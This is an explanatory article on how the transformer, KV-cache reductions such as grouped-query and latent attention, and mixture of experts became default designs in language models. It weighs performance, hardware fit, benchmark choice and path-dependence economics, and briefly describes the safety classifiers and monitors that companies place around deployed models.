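# Which AI architectures and safety methods become default, and why

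## What counts as a default in AI development?

In AI development, a default is the design or method that most developers use unless they have a specific reason not to. The term applies both to a model's architecture, the arrangement of computations that developers fix before training, and to safety methods, such as the filters a company places around a finished model. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, closely resemble each other in both respects. *Challenging Quadratic Attention* (Fichtl, Bohn and colleagues, 2025) describes the transformer, an architecture introduced in 2017, as the backbone of most of them. Developers usually adjust these models' behaviour with human or automatic feedback and run them behind software that looks for misuse.

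### One request, from text to answer

The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explained in September 2026 how current models reason, using the example of a user who asks for two numbers whose sum is 10 and whose product is 21.

Software cuts the question into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and a feedforward network then processes each token's vector separately. Large models have dozens of layers, which can differ from one another. MiniMax-M3, for example, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists 3 of its layers as using one kind of attention and 57 as using another.

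Attention works by matching. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and combines the values in those proportions. With the queries, keys and values stacked in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and with $d_k$ for the length of a key, the formula is

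$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The softmax function converts the scores into weights, and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the scores from growing too large. In the example, a high weight on "product" lets the vector for 21 include the information that 21 is the result of a multiplication.

This matching takes a lot of computation because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A prompt ten times as long needs roughly a hundred times as many comparisons. To avoid recomputing keys and values for every new token, the system stores them in a KV cache, which has separate entries for each layer and grows in proportion to the text's length.

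At the end of the stack, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. A current reasoning model uses many of these rounds to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning in ordinary tokens, before it answers. In Raschka's example, the chain starts with 5 and 5, gives their product as 25, and then moves on to 3 and 7, which meet both conditions. The answer can then be a single line. OpenAI hides most of the chain from its users, and Raschka cautions that a chain may not faithfully describe everything that happens inside the model.

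Safety layers, which are separate from the transformer's layers, surround this process. Each is a component that checks requests, answers or actions, either from outside the main model or by reading its internal states. OpenAI uses classifiers, which sort material into categories such as harmless and harmful, and also searches for misuse offline. With GPT-5.6 it added classifiers that look for cyber abuse in the model's activations, the numbers that the transformer's layers produce as they process a text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes another monitor for the company's flagship model. It covers all external use in which the model operates tools, and looks for actions that conflict with what people intended. OpenAI says this monitor has a "significant compute cost". None of these checks should flag a question about sums and products.

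### How developers make such a system

Developers choose the architecture first, including the number of layers and the kind of attention, and changing it later is awkward. Nanbeige4.2-3B is a small model that runs text through the same layers twice. According to Raschka, its developers got better results by training that design from scratch than by converting a finished transformer. However, Tan and colleagues describe several ways to convert a trained model by replacing some of its attention layers, usually with more training afterwards.

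In pretraining, the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not consistently answer questions or decline to. Safety work can begin at this stage. OpenAI filtered Astra's training data, partly to reduce personal information, and says that changes to the composition of the pretraining data helped improve the model's alignment (roughly, its tendency to act as its developers intend).

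Post-training covers all training after that. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, developers train the model towards answers that people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, they use an automatic check of whether the model has solved a task, such as a mathematics problem or a series of clicks in a desktop program. Much of reasoning models' skill with chains of thought comes from this second method. Refusals also come from post-training. OpenAI lists them alongside its classifiers as protection against misuse, but the model itself produces them, so removing every safety layer would leave them in place.

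Deployment puts the finished model into a product, together with its safety layers. Developers sometimes pursue one goal in both training and deployment. For example, for users under 18, OpenAI trained Astra to avoid romantic roleplay and separately built product features that hide some sensitive content and encourage breaks. OpenAI's system card includes a benchmark of difficult conversations, but OpenAI ran it without the system-level safeguards, so the scores measure the model and not the product people use.

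### Testing the definition

An option is a default when most teams use it and rarely have to justify choosing it. For example, a team building a language model rarely has to explain why it used a transformer, but it would have to explain using another architecture. An option can be mistaken for a default because it is the most used, performs best, is the easiest to obtain or is required by a rule, but none of these is enough to make it one.

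*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) measures use by tracking which open-weight models people adapt for their own purposes. Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new adaptations in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. People have to choose a base before adapting it, so this share is better evidence of a real decision than download counts are. Qwen fits the definition of a default well, but only as a base for adaptation. Among models with more than 250 billion parameters, the Chinese company DeepSeek has 47% of downloads, and Qwen does not lead. A default is always specific to a group of developers and a particular job, and a claim that leaves out the group is hard to check.

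A model can perform best for months without becoming the default. DeepSeek V3 put Chinese models ahead of American ones in December 2024 on Arena, a site where people compare anonymous answers. But Meta's Llama reached its all-time lead in downloads in the first quarter of 2025, and Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads only in late July. Part of the delay is because total downloads include all of Llama's earlier ones. Lambert and Brand think a small lead in quality can produce a large lead in adoption, since users of open models tend to choose the best one. Their dates are compatible with that if we allow for the lag.

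Ease of access can raise a model's download count even when the model gets little use. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) gives OPT-125M as an example of a model with many downloads and minimal actual use. It is tiny by current standards, and vLLM, a popular program for running language models, downloads it automatically as part of its own software tests. OPT-125M could fairly be called a default for checking that software works, but its download count is not evidence that developers build products on it.

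Legal requirements can differ from common practice. The European Union's AI Act sets transparency requirements for general-purpose models, and California has passed a transparency law for frontier AI. Yet Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score of the companies they assessed fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The two years used different indicators and partly different companies, and the index does not measure compliance with either law. Still, most of the companies scored in both years declined, and signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models scored only slightly higher than the rest. Openness about training data was therefore not a default in 2025, though the law would make it one if every developer came to comply.

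### Measuring adoption

There is no public register of what developers build, so researchers rely on indirect evidence, such as inventories of released models. Tan and colleagues compiled one from papers, model cards and published configurations. It covers 59 releases from 14 model families and shows attention designs diversifying. When a developer had disclosed too little about a design, they marked it as undisclosed. They chose the entries by judgement and did not weight them by market share, so a model with a hundred million users counts the same as one that hardly anybody runs. The inventory is therefore useful for studying what developers have built, but not for estimating what people rely on.

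The configuration files that developers publish with open weights list settings such as the number of layers. They are among the strongest evidence about a model's architecture, but they need checking against the code. ByteDance's Ouro model, for instance, includes a mechanism for choosing how many passes to make through its layers, but Raschka points out that the released implementation computes all four passes regardless.

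Defaults can also be measured by counting the software libraries that models use. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of 2 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, found that the most common library there is "transformers". The library also supports models that don't use the transformer architecture, so the label is better evidence that a model works with common tools than that it is a transformer.

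Downloads are the most popular measure and need the most careful interpretation. Lambert and Brand count any request for a model's files, including requests from automated scripts. Longpre and colleagues count one download per user per day and, for many of their results, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. The first study covers about 1,500 mainstream language models, and the second covers 851,000 models of every kind. These differences help explain why Qwen has close to half of all downloads in the first study but only 4.6% of downloads of recent models in the second, where groups that only repackage other people's models also count as developers.

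A method can be the default for one kind of model and still look rare in a broader sample. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many parallel blocks of parameters for each token, made up 1.6% of 2025 downloads in Longpre and colleagues' sample of the most downloaded models. Models trained with RLHF made up 4.1%. Both shares are low, but the sample includes image generators and small text classifiers, for which neither method is the usual choice. Among the eleven high-performing open-weight language models that Tan and colleagues compared in September 2026, ten use a mixture-of-experts design.

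Download counts can understate or overstate how much a model is used. A company that downloads a model once and serves it to millions of people adds one to the count, while test scripts add thousands. Lambert and Brand suspect that scripts inflate the figures most for unusual architectures, because developers may use one small model to test support for an entire new design. Download counts therefore probably make some alternatives to the transformer look more widely adopted than they are.

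Counting the tokens that models process gets closer to measuring real use. Lambert and Brand use token counts from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. Meta's share there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, although Llama still accounted for about a tenth of new adaptations. The zero may overstate the decline, since OpenRouter supplied data on only the ten most used open models each month. Longpre and colleagues considered using OpenRouter but decided against it because it has few users and its figures favour models that have no other paid access. Lambert and Brand reply in effect that all the measures show the same trend. That is true of the broad shift from American to Chinese models, but much less so of a single family like Llama.

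All these counts rely heavily on open-weight models, because closed developers disclose little about their architecture. Longpre and colleagues cite an estimate that closed models account for 80% of usage and 95% of revenue. If that is right, the well-documented models are the smaller part of the field. System cards, the safety reports that companies publish with new models, add little. The training section of Astra's card covers data filtering and reinforcement learning but doesn't name an architecture, and press reports that the model reuses its layers are unconfirmed. The cards are more informative about safety layers, but each company decides what to include, and Wan and colleagues found that companies often report test results in too little detail for outsiders to reproduce them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release open weights but still averaged 30 on the transparency index, below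 the overall mean. As a result, there is better evidence for claims about default architectures than for claims about default training or safety methods.

### Why one option might win

Performance is the obvious explanation for why a design becomes a default, since developers have reason to copy one that yields a better model for the same training budget. Running costs may matter more once a model has many users, because every answer uses memory and computing time. Designs that run well on current chips and software also have an advantage. Copying other developers saves the expense of testing alternatives, but it can spread a choice that nobody has compared with anything else. Liability gives a company reason to adopt precautions that it could point to in court after an accident. Laws can also require practices that developers would otherwise skip.

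## Why did the transformer become the standard architecture?

Until 2017 the usual networks for translation and language modelling were recurrent, meaning they read a text one token at a time and carried a running summary forward. The transformer replaced them within a few years. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) already called it the de facto choice for processing sequences. It may have become standard because it is a better design, or because it suited the chips and software researchers already had.

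### Training in sequence and training in parallel

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers, called a hidden state, that summarises the text so far. At position $t$ it computes a new state $h_t$ from the previous state and the current token's vector $x_t$:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

For the text "The product is 21", the network computes $h_1$ from "The", then $h_2$ from $h_1$ and "product", and so on. It can't start on $h_4$ until it has $h_3$, so a training text of 1,000 tokens takes 1,000 steps in a row, however many processors the chip has. Developers can train on several texts at once, but memory limits how many long texts fit in one batch. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues noted this limit in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer.

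Within a transformer layer, each token's query, key and value depend only on that token's own vector, not on a hidden state passed along from earlier tokens, so the layer can compute them for all tokens at once. If the matrix $X$ has one row per token and $W_Q$ is a matrix of learned parameters, then $Q = XW_Q$ contains every query. Two similar multiplications give the keys $K$ and the values, and $QK^{\top}$ gives every comparison between tokens.

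A transformer can process every position in a text at once during training because the whole text already exists. To keep later tokens from influencing a prediction, the attention layer sets their scores to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. A single pass then produces a next-token prediction at every position. The layers still run one after another, but the 2017 model had only six in each of its two halves.

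The advantage applies to training and to reading a prompt. When a transformer writes an answer, it must finish each token before starting the next, as a recurrent network does, and it must also store a KV cache.

Attention also shortens the route between distant tokens. In a recurrent network, information from the first token must be preserved through every intermediate update to affect the last token. In a transformer, attention gives the last token direct access to the first within one layer. Vaswani and colleagues argued that shorter routes make long-range connections easier to learn.

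The drawback of attention is the number of comparisons it makes between tokens. For a text of $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, an attention layer needs on the order of $n^2d$ operations and a recurrent layer $nd^2$, so the ratio between them is $n/d$. The smaller of the 2017 models used vectors of length 512, so attention would need about a tenth as many operations as recurrence for a sentence of 50 tokens and about ten times as many for a text of 5,000. The design therefore needed relatively little computation for the single sentences that translation systems handled at the time.

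Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips researchers were already using to train neural networks, work best on large matrix multiplications, which split into many small calculations that the chip can do simultaneously. A recurrent network processing one text multiplies a matrix by a single vector at each step, which leaves most of the chip idle. During training, a transformer multiplies a matrix by the vectors of all the text's tokens at once.

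Of the two known kinds of attention, Vaswani and colleagues chose dot-product attention because it suited the available tools. Additive attention scores each match between a query and a key with a small neural network, while dot-product attention multiplies the two. In theory both take a similar amount of computation, but existing code for matrix multiplication made dot products much faster in practice. Plain dot products did worse than additive attention when the keys were long, so the team divided them by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to compensate.

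### Early results against the alternatives

"Attention Is All You Need" (2017) tested the transformer on translation using BLEU, a score for how closely a machine's output matches human translations. The larger of its two models scored 28.4 on English to German, more than 2 points above the best earlier systems, including combinations of several models. It scored 41.8 on English to French, a record for a single model, after three and a half days of training on eight Nvidia P100 GPUs.

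The smaller model trained for only 12 hours on the same machine and scored 27.3 in German. GNMT, Google's own recurrent system, had scored 24.6 with about seven times as much computation. In French the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below GNMT's 39.92.

Parallel training can't explain all of the transformer's advantage. ConvS2S, a rival system that combined each token with its neighbours using convolution, also processed all positions in parallel. Yet it scored 25.16 on translation into German, below the smaller transformer, and needed about three times as much computation. Unlike the transformer, ConvS2S needed more operations to connect tokens that were further apart. This is some evidence that direct connections between tokens also helped, though the two systems differed in other ways.

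Three years later, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) compared transformers with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), which are recurrent networks whose learned gates control what the hidden state keeps. They trained both on the same web text, 1,024 tokens at a time. With equal numbers of parameters, the LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a text as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less well. A plausible reason is that a hidden state has a fixed size and has to drop details as the text grows.

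Kaplan and colleagues compared models with similar parameter counts rather than equal training time, so the slowness of recurrent training did not put the LSTMs at a disadvantage. This makes the result better evidence about design than a comparison at equal training time would be. Engineering effort may still account for part of the gap, since four people developed the team's optimised transformer code and one contributed the LSTM experiments. The result also provides little evidence about newer recurrent designs, some of which developers now combine with attention in hybrid architectures.

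The same study gave developers a reason to stay with the transformer once they had it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the loss $L$, a measure of prediction error, falls predictably as the number of parameters $N$ grows:

$$L(N) \approx \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}$$

Here $N_c$ is a constant that depends on the vocabulary and how text is split into tokens. Doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%. The transformer's proportions mattered much less than its number of parameters. A short, wide model with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers, after the researchers adjusted for small differences in size. A developer with more money could therefore expect to get a better model by enlarging the same design, but had no such forecast for a new architecture.

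### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her earliest example is Charles Babbage's analytical engine of 1837, a mechanical computer that could in principle carry out any calculation. Babbage never built it, partly because he had trouble making precise enough components. Engineers rediscovered several of its central ideas about a century later, when they had the electronics to test them.

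Neural networks had a similar wait. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's parameters, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks for images. Most of the field accepted deep networks as promising only about three decades after these advances. Hooker largely blames the central processing units (CPUs) in ordinary computers. CPUs handle complicated instructions well but move data to and from memory through a narrow channel, which made them impractical for training networks with many layers.

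Engineers developed GPUs for graphics and video games, but the chips turned out to be much better than CPUs at training neural networks. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

Software can have the same effect. Until the mid-1990s, AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog, two programming languages that suited the logical rules of symbolic AI but made neural networks cumbersome to write. Some specialised computers of the period, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, also favoured logic programs. Hooker argues that symbolic AI stayed popular for so long partly because it fitted these tools easily.

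None of these cases involves the transformer. They are also better evidence that good ideas can be delayed than that bad ones can win permanently, since symbolic AI lost its lead once neural networks had suitable chips. Unlike Babbage, the transformer's inventors knew which chips they had and designed for them, so "lottery" overstates the role of luck. But GPUs do seem to have narrowed the options beforehand, by favouring neural networks over symbolic methods and then parallel networks over sequential ones.

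### The benchmark lottery

Researchers mostly judge new methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test tasks. Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) argued in *The Benchmark Lottery* that the choice of tasks can make one method look superior when its algorithm is no better. They compared the scores of about 55 models trained by Narang and colleagues on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test with eight tasks. Across the 70 possible combinations of four tasks, six different models came first. For the top three or top five models, almost 60 of the 70 rankings disagreed with one another.

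Timing also matters, because once a method has a good reputation, more people tune it and its scores rise further. Dehghani and colleagues ask how far another class of models might have come with the same money and talent.

The transformer was first tested on translation, where it did very well. On a test of subject-verb agreement, however, researchers have argued that recurrent networks handle the hierarchical structure of sentences better than transformers do. If that had been the field's main test in 2017, the transformer might have spread more slowly.

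Still, the benchmark lottery best explains rankings among models with similar scores. Many of the 55 models were transformer variants that scored close together, so small changes could reorder them. The transformer often led other designs by much more. Narang and colleagues tested lightweight convolution, which replaces attention with an operation on neighbouring tokens that takes less computation. It averaged 63.07 on SuperGLUE, against 71.66 for the ordinary transformer, and also did worse at summarising and translating. The two tied on a question-answering test.

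### Attempts to improve the transformer

The transformer has proved hard to improve on, which suggests that it didn't win mainly by luck. Narang and colleagues rebuilt more than 40 published modifications in one codebase and tested them with fixed training settings, mostly on models with about 223 million parameters. Most of the changes brought no meaningful gain, although their inventors had reported one.

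Some of the changes that did help were small, such as SwiGLU, a different function inside the feedforward network. Others made the model slower or gave it more parameters. A third group, including mixture of experts, came from the codebase that the team used for its tests. To check for mistakes, the team wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied all confirmed that the new versions were correct. Narang and colleagues concluded that improvements to the transformer often depend on details of the original code or task.

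The Universal Transformer, an early looped transformer that applies the same block of parameters repeatedly, performed worse than the ordinary transformer even after tuning. Trying 25 configurations reduced its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, but the ordinary transformer had reached 2.182 after the same number of training steps.

Another case looks like a small software lottery. Product key memory, a way of looking up stored information, ended training with a lower loss than the ordinary transformer. In principle it needs only slightly more computation, but in this codebase it ran at about a fourteenth of the speed. The researchers attributed its very high operation count to an inefficient implementation. A team choosing an architecture by testing it in this codebase would have dropped product key memory.

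Zhao, Lu and colleagues repeated the exercise at Tencent in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B* (2026), testing 19 mostly newer modifications on models with 1.2 billion parameters. They trained three copies of the baseline from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found that only two changes were clearly better than the baseline and five were clearly worse.

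The best modification was Softpick, which sets small attention weights to exactly zero and raised the average score on 12 tests by 0.9 percentage points. HybridNorm, which changes where in each layer the model rescales its numbers, added 0.7 points. But HybridNorm failed to train in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters, so a developer who had adopted it based on the smaller model's results would have had to start again.

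Both studies may favour the ordinary transformer because they used fixed training settings of a kind developers already knew worked for it, and a different design might need different settings. Narang and colleagues reply that a useful improvement shouldn't need much tuning. This is sensible advice for engineers, but it doesn't tell us which design is best when each gets the settings that suit it. Zhao and colleagues also excluded designs that replace the transformer altogether. Their results therefore show that the transformer is hard to improve in small steps, but leave open whether something very different would be better.

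Developers do adopt small improvements that work. SwiGLU was one of the successes of 2021, and by 2026 it was part of the baseline that Zhao and colleagues tried to beat.

### How an early lead can become permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur showed how a technology can win without being the better one. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), he imagined two technologies, A and B, that become more valuable as more people adopt them, for example because experience using them leads to better versions. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each buys whichever is worth more to them when they arrive, and keeps it.

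Suppose that each earlier adopter adds $r$ to a technology's value, and that a newcomer considers B better by $d$ when the two have equal numbers of adopters. If $n_A$ people have adopted A and $n_B$ have adopted B, the newcomer will still choose A when

$$r\,n_A - r\,n_B > d, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad n_A - n_B > \frac{d}{r}$$

*Path Dependence*, a survey by the economist Douglas Puffert, gives an example with numbers adapted from Arthur. A newcomer who prefers B values it at 10 and A at 8 before anyone has adopted either, and every ten adopters add 1 to a technology's value. So $d$ is 2, $r$ is 0.1, and A's lead is secure once it exceeds 20 adopters. With 81 adopters for A and 60 for B, this newcomer values A at 16.1 and B at 16. From then on, even people who prefer B choose A, and each of them adds to A's lead.

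Until one technology is 21 buyers ahead, the lead goes up or down by one with each buyer, as if by the toss of a coin. Reaching that lead takes about 440 buyers on average, and the two technologies are equally likely to win.

Neither technology in this example is better for everyone, so the outcome isn't clearly wasteful. Arthur also considered a case in which it is. Everyone values A at 10 and B at 4 at first, and each adopter raises the value of the technology they choose, by 0.1 for A or 0.3 for B. The first buyer picks A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and so everyone after that picks A too. But if everyone had picked B instead, it would have been worth more than A to anyone arriving after the first 30 adopters, and a group of 100 would have received a total value of 1,885 rather than 1,495. A new architecture could be in B's position if it starts out behind and improves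 only when many people work on it.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis objected in 1995 that people in real markets can plan ahead. The owner of B could sell it below cost at first and raise the price once it caught on. If nobody finds this worthwhile, they argued, switching probably costs more than it would bring. They also said nobody had shown a real case of people being stuck with a worse technology when they could have foreseen that outcome and profitably avoided it.

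The QWERTY keyboard had been the best-known candidate for an inferior standard that survived. The economist Paul David argued that it lasted because typists had already learned it. Liebowitz and Margolis found that the experiments favouring the rival Dvorak keyboard were dubious, and cited studies that put Dvorak's advantage at no more than 2 to 6 percent.

Puffert replies that people often can't tell in advance which new technology will turn out better. He points to railways, where George Stephenson kept the track width he knew from horse-drawn coal wagons, and that width became the most common in the world even though most engineers preferred wider track. Foresight may not help anyway, because rational expectations about what later buyers will choose can make lock-in more likely, as Arthur found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989).

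AI architectures are less prone to this kind of lock-in than railways. A railway company has to match its neighbours' track width for trains to cross between networks, but two chatbots can exchange text whatever their architectures. A company that found a much better design could keep it secret and profit from a better model, which is the sort of incentive Liebowitz and Margolis had in mind.

Developers do share code, chips and experience. Someone who leaves the transformer may have to write fast code, find new training settings and pay for runs that fail, so a rival that is only slightly better isn't worth the trouble. These shared benefits probably level off, though. The thousandth company to use a software library adds much less to its value than the tenth did. In Arthur's terms, $r$ shrinks as adoption grows. This limits the incumbent's advantage, and a rival that is better by more than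 that limit can still win.

### Better design or better fit?

The evidence supports both explanations, each for a different part of the transformer's success. Direct connections between tokens appear to be a real design advantage. In a comparison that ignored training speed, LSTMs fell behind the transformer on later tokens. ConvS2S also lost to the transformer, although it too could process tokens in parallel. Lightweight convolution produced worse models than the transformer even though it ran about 16% faster on Google's own AI chips.

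The transformer's fit with GPUs explains why it spread so quickly, and why developers could enlarge it so far, better than lock-in does. That fit is also one of the design's merits for anyone who has to buy computing time. Shared tools do make it harder to switch to another architecture, but none of these studies found a superior one held back only by that difficulty.

A cleaner test would train two designs to the same quality and report the number of operations and hours each one took. If a rival needed fewer operations but more hours, the tools would be the obstacle. Narang and colleagues came closest to this by publishing both operation counts and measured speeds.

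The test would also have to give each design the same tuning budget, run it on several kinds of chip, and use benchmarks chosen beforehand. This would be hard to do. Hooker notes that researchers lack a cheap and easy way to compare algorithms across different hardware.

Changes in software are more practical evidence. Writing fast code for a neglected design doesn't change its mathematics, so if its results in a fixed amount of training time then improve sharply and developers adopt it, poor tools had been holding it back.

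### The effect of newer chips and libraries

Chips have become more specialised since GPUs first made deep networks practical. Hooker cites estimates that a new chip typically costs 30 to 80 million dollars and takes two to three years to develop. Manufacturers therefore concentrate on operations they expect customers to need for years, and matrix multiplication is the safest choice.

Hooker illustrates this effect on other ideas with the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to cope better with rotated objects. In 2019, Google researchers Paul Barham and Michael Isard reported that it was hard to train. Its unusual operations ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

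Specialised chips have probably given the transformer an advantage over designs that use unusual operations. The advantage is smaller over rivals that also consist mostly of matrix multiplications. The mixture-of-experts design, for instance, still uses ordinary feedforward networks, and it has spread widely among large open-weight models.

Shared libraries have made alternatives easier to try, since a team can now replace one part of the architecture and keep most of its existing code. Overall, newer tools seem to have led to more changes in the original form of attention, which developers now vary a good deal, than in the transformer's general layout. This is inferred from what developers build. Measured speeds for the same rival designs on successive generations of chips would be stronger evidence.

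## How do the costs of running a model decide which designs spread?

Two of the most widespread changes to the transformer are smaller KV caches and mixture of experts. Developers adopted smaller KV caches mainly to make models cheaper to run. Mixture of experts also reduces the cost of training, but it only became common once engineers worked out how to run it efficiently.

### Training costs and serving costs

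A developer pays once to train a model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. That covers only the official training run, not the earlier research and experiments.

Serving costs grow with every token that users send or receive. Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as processing one for a user, because training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so serving about 44 trillion tokens would take as much arithmetic as training it did. Serving would match training in chip time after fewer tokens, because chips are much less efficient when generating answers than when training.

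Prices give a rough idea of which tokens are expensive to process. Kimi (2026), the model team at the Chinese company Moonshot AI, charges $15 per million output tokens for its open-weight model Kimi K3. Input costs $3 per million tokens, or $0.30 if the keys and values for that text are still cached. These prices include any margin the company adds, but the fivefold gap between output and uncached input is consistent with how a transformer processes input tokens in parallel and generates output tokens one at a time.

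Training and running costs also overlap, because reinforcement learning requires a model to write large numbers of sample answers. A design that produces tokens cheaply therefore makes this part of training cheaper too. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the speed of producing these samples as a critical bottleneck.

### How memory traffic limits token production

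A chip has to fetch a model's parameters from memory before it can calculate with them. Suppose a model has 30 billion parameters of 2 bytes each, or 60 GB, and uses all of them for every token. A chip that reads 3 terabytes per second needs 20 milliseconds to fetch them. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 60 billion operations. At 600 trillion operations per second, these take 0.1 milliseconds, so the chip would spend over 99% of its time waiting for data.

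The usual remedy is to serve many users together. If the chip in this example handles 200 conversations at once, it can fetch each parameter once and use it 200 times. But each conversation has its own KV cache, which the chip has to read separately. According to *FengHuang* (2025), a study of memory systems for AI, serving programs such as SGLang reserve most of a GPU's memory for these caches. With a smaller cache, the chip has less to read for each token and can hold more conversations.

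DeepSeek also uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise sit idle. A small extra module predicts one token further ahead, and the main model checks that prediction while it produces the next token. Zhao and colleagues report that the main model accepts 80 to 90% of these predictions and that generation runs 1.8 times as fast.

### Sharing keys and values between heads

An attention layer runs several copies of the matching operation side by side. Each copy is called a head, and in the original design each has its own queries, keys and values. The size of the KV cache in bytes is

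$$\text{cache} = 2 \times L \times H \times d \times b \times n$$

The 2 counts both keys and values. $L$ is the number of layers, $H$ is the number of heads with their own keys and values (KV heads), $d$ is the length of each key or value, $b$ is the number of bytes per number, and $n$ is the number of tokens.

In a model with 80 layers, 64 KV heads, a head size of 128 and 2 bytes per number, each token needs 2 × 80 × 64 × 128 × 2 = 2,621,440 bytes. A text of 131,072 tokens, about the length of a novel, needs about 344 GB, so a single conversation of that length would fill more than four 80 GB GPUs. With 8 KV heads, the same text needs about 43 GB.

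Grouped-query attention makes this saving by letting several query heads share one set of keys and values. In the example, 64 query heads would form 8 groups. Noam Shazeer, one of the transformer's inventors, had proposed a more extreme version in 2019, called multi-query attention, in which all query heads share a single set.

*GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) compared these designs at Google using T5 XXL, a model that turns one text into another. With ordinary attention, the model averaged 47.2 on tests of summarising, translating and answering questions, and took 1.51 seconds per sample. Multi-query attention cut the time to 0.24 seconds but lowered the score to 46.6. Grouped-query attention with 8 groups scored 47.1 and took 0.28 seconds, making the model about five times as fast as the original with a loss of 0.1 points.

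Multi-query attention was the cheapest option to run, but it was unreliable. In one set of experiments, smaller models trained with it from scratch often had sudden jumps in loss during pretraining, and they failed completely when trained further on long inputs. It also saves less memory than the formula for cache size suggests when a large model runs on several chips, because each chip usually needs its own copy of the shared keys and values. Grouped-query attention with eight groups avoids this duplication on eight chips, because each chip can store the keys and values for a different group.

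Switching an existing model to grouped-query attention took little compute. Ainslie and colleagues averaged the matrices that produce keys and values within each group, then continued pretraining for 5% of the original number of steps. They didn't train a grouped model of that size from scratch, so it's unclear whether conversion reduces quality. By 2024, both Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen-2.5 72B used grouped-query attention. The Qwen model's cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, the same as in the 8-head example.

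### Compressing keys and values

DeepSeek-V2 introduced another way to shrink the cache in 2024, called multi-head latent attention. From each token's vector $h_t$, the layer computes a much shorter latent vector $c_t$, and then reconstructs the keys and values for all the heads from it:

$$c_t = W_D h_t, \qquad k_t = W_K c_t, \qquad v_t = W_V c_t$$

The model learns all three matrices during training. The cache has to contain only $c_t$ and a short additional key that carries the token's position.

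DeepSeek-V3 has 128 heads of size 128, so ordinary attention would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. Latent attention stores 576 (512 for the latent vector and 64 for the position key), about 1/57 as many.

The table shows Zhao and colleagues' per-token figures for three models alongside the 64-head example. The last column shows each figure multiplied by 131,072 tokens.

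| Model | Attention | Cache per token | Cache for 131,072 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example with 64 KV heads | Ordinary | 2,621 KB | 344 GB |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Grouped-query | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | Grouped-query | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Latent | 70 KB | 9 GB |

DeepSeek-V3's cache is about a seventh the size of Llama's, partly because it uses latent attention and partly because it has 61 layers to Llama's 126. Per layer, its cache is about 3.6 times smaller than with grouped-query attention. The reduction relative to ordinary attention also depends on the baseline. *FengHuang* gives a figure of up to tenfold, while DeepSeek-V3's own dimensions imply 57-fold.

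Reconstructing the keys and values takes extra arithmetic, which is worthwhile when memory access is mostly what limits the chip's speed. The effect on quality is less certain. DeepSeek describes latent attention as comparable to ordinary attention, while *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) says it performs better. The review's claim is based on DeepSeek's own V2 paper, so the claim that the two are comparable seems safer.

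### How mixture of experts works

Most of a large model's parameters are usually in the feedforward networks, and in a dense model every token uses all of those parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few for each token. DeepSeek-V3 does this in every layer after the third, choosing from 256 experts in each.

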